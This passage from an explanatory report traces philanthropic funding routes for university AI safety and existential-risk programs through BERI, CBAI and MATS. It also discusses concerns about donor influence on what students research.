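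Open Philanthropy's support for Chicago went only to the university in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago* page lists $285,000 for 2023, and Open Philanthropy recommended $301,800 in 2024. The funding first included BERI in May 2025, when Open Philanthropy divided $380,800 between it and the university. The university's share was $244,728, according to Good Ventures, which leaves $136,072 for BERI.

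The total rose by 26% while the part the university paid fell by 19%, so BERI probably took over some of Chicago's earlier costs as well as any new ones. SERI's fellowship apparently moved the other way, from BERI back to Stanford, so a university can evidently run such a program with or without BERI.

There is no documented case of BERI supporting a club run entirely by students. SERI comes closest, but professors have always been in charge of it. BERI may have helped other student groups with small purchases that never appeared in a public grant.

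### The route at Harvard and MIT

Student groups at Harvard and MIT get their funding through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety education. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* page lists an October 2024 grant of $1,170,000 to CBAI for the operating costs of Harvard's AI Safety Student Team and MIT AI Alignment. Open Philanthropy has also recommended $550,000 for AI safety education and outreach to Harvard students, $387,741 for outreach and education that included support for both groups, and $78,000 for a workshop for organisers of university AI groups. The four grants total about $2.19 million.

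Like BERI, CBAI is a charity outside the university that receives money and uses it to help people inside. But CBAI also has its own educational program. BERI waits for a professor or program director to ask for something, whereas CBAI can decide that Harvard students need a course and organise one. This probably suits students better. Undergraduates are busy, often inexperienced, and leave after four years, so a club may need somebody to keep it going more than it needs somebody to pay its bills. Running its own program also gives CBAI and its donors more influence over what students learn.

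### Recruitment and donors' influence

One objection to all these programs is that wealthy donors are using them to draw students towards the donors' own view of which problems matter. Good Ventures gave this some support by filing the 2023 Chicago grant under "growing and empowering the EA community" (EA stands for effective altruism). A student who applied for a summer of research on nuclear weapons might not expect the funder to count it as building a movement.

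In the funder's defence, it published these labels itself, and a fellowship that teaches people about pandemics doesn't force them to agree with its funder. SERI's fellows also proposed their own research questions, within the program's criteria. Universities often accept money from donors with strong opinions. The concern is more serious when one donor pays for nearly everything, because a program that disappoints that donor may have no other source of funding.

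About 96% of the cash donations MATS lists for 2025 came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Good Ventures. AI companies give it much less. MATS received credits from Google in November 2025, which it values at $100,000, and access to OpenAI's products in March 2026, which it values at $120,000. These companies probably influence MATS more as employers than as donors, because scholars who hope to work at one of them have a reason to choose research its staff will like.

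BERI has less say than CBAI or MATS over what students study, since it doesn't teach them or choose their mentors, but the objection still applies to it in one respect. University rules slow spending down, but they also let the university notice and object to what outside donors are paying for on its campus. When BERI pays for a contractor or a student's stipend, the university may have no part in the decision. This hardly matters for a laptop or a plane ticket, but it matters more for a program that is trying to influence students' careers.
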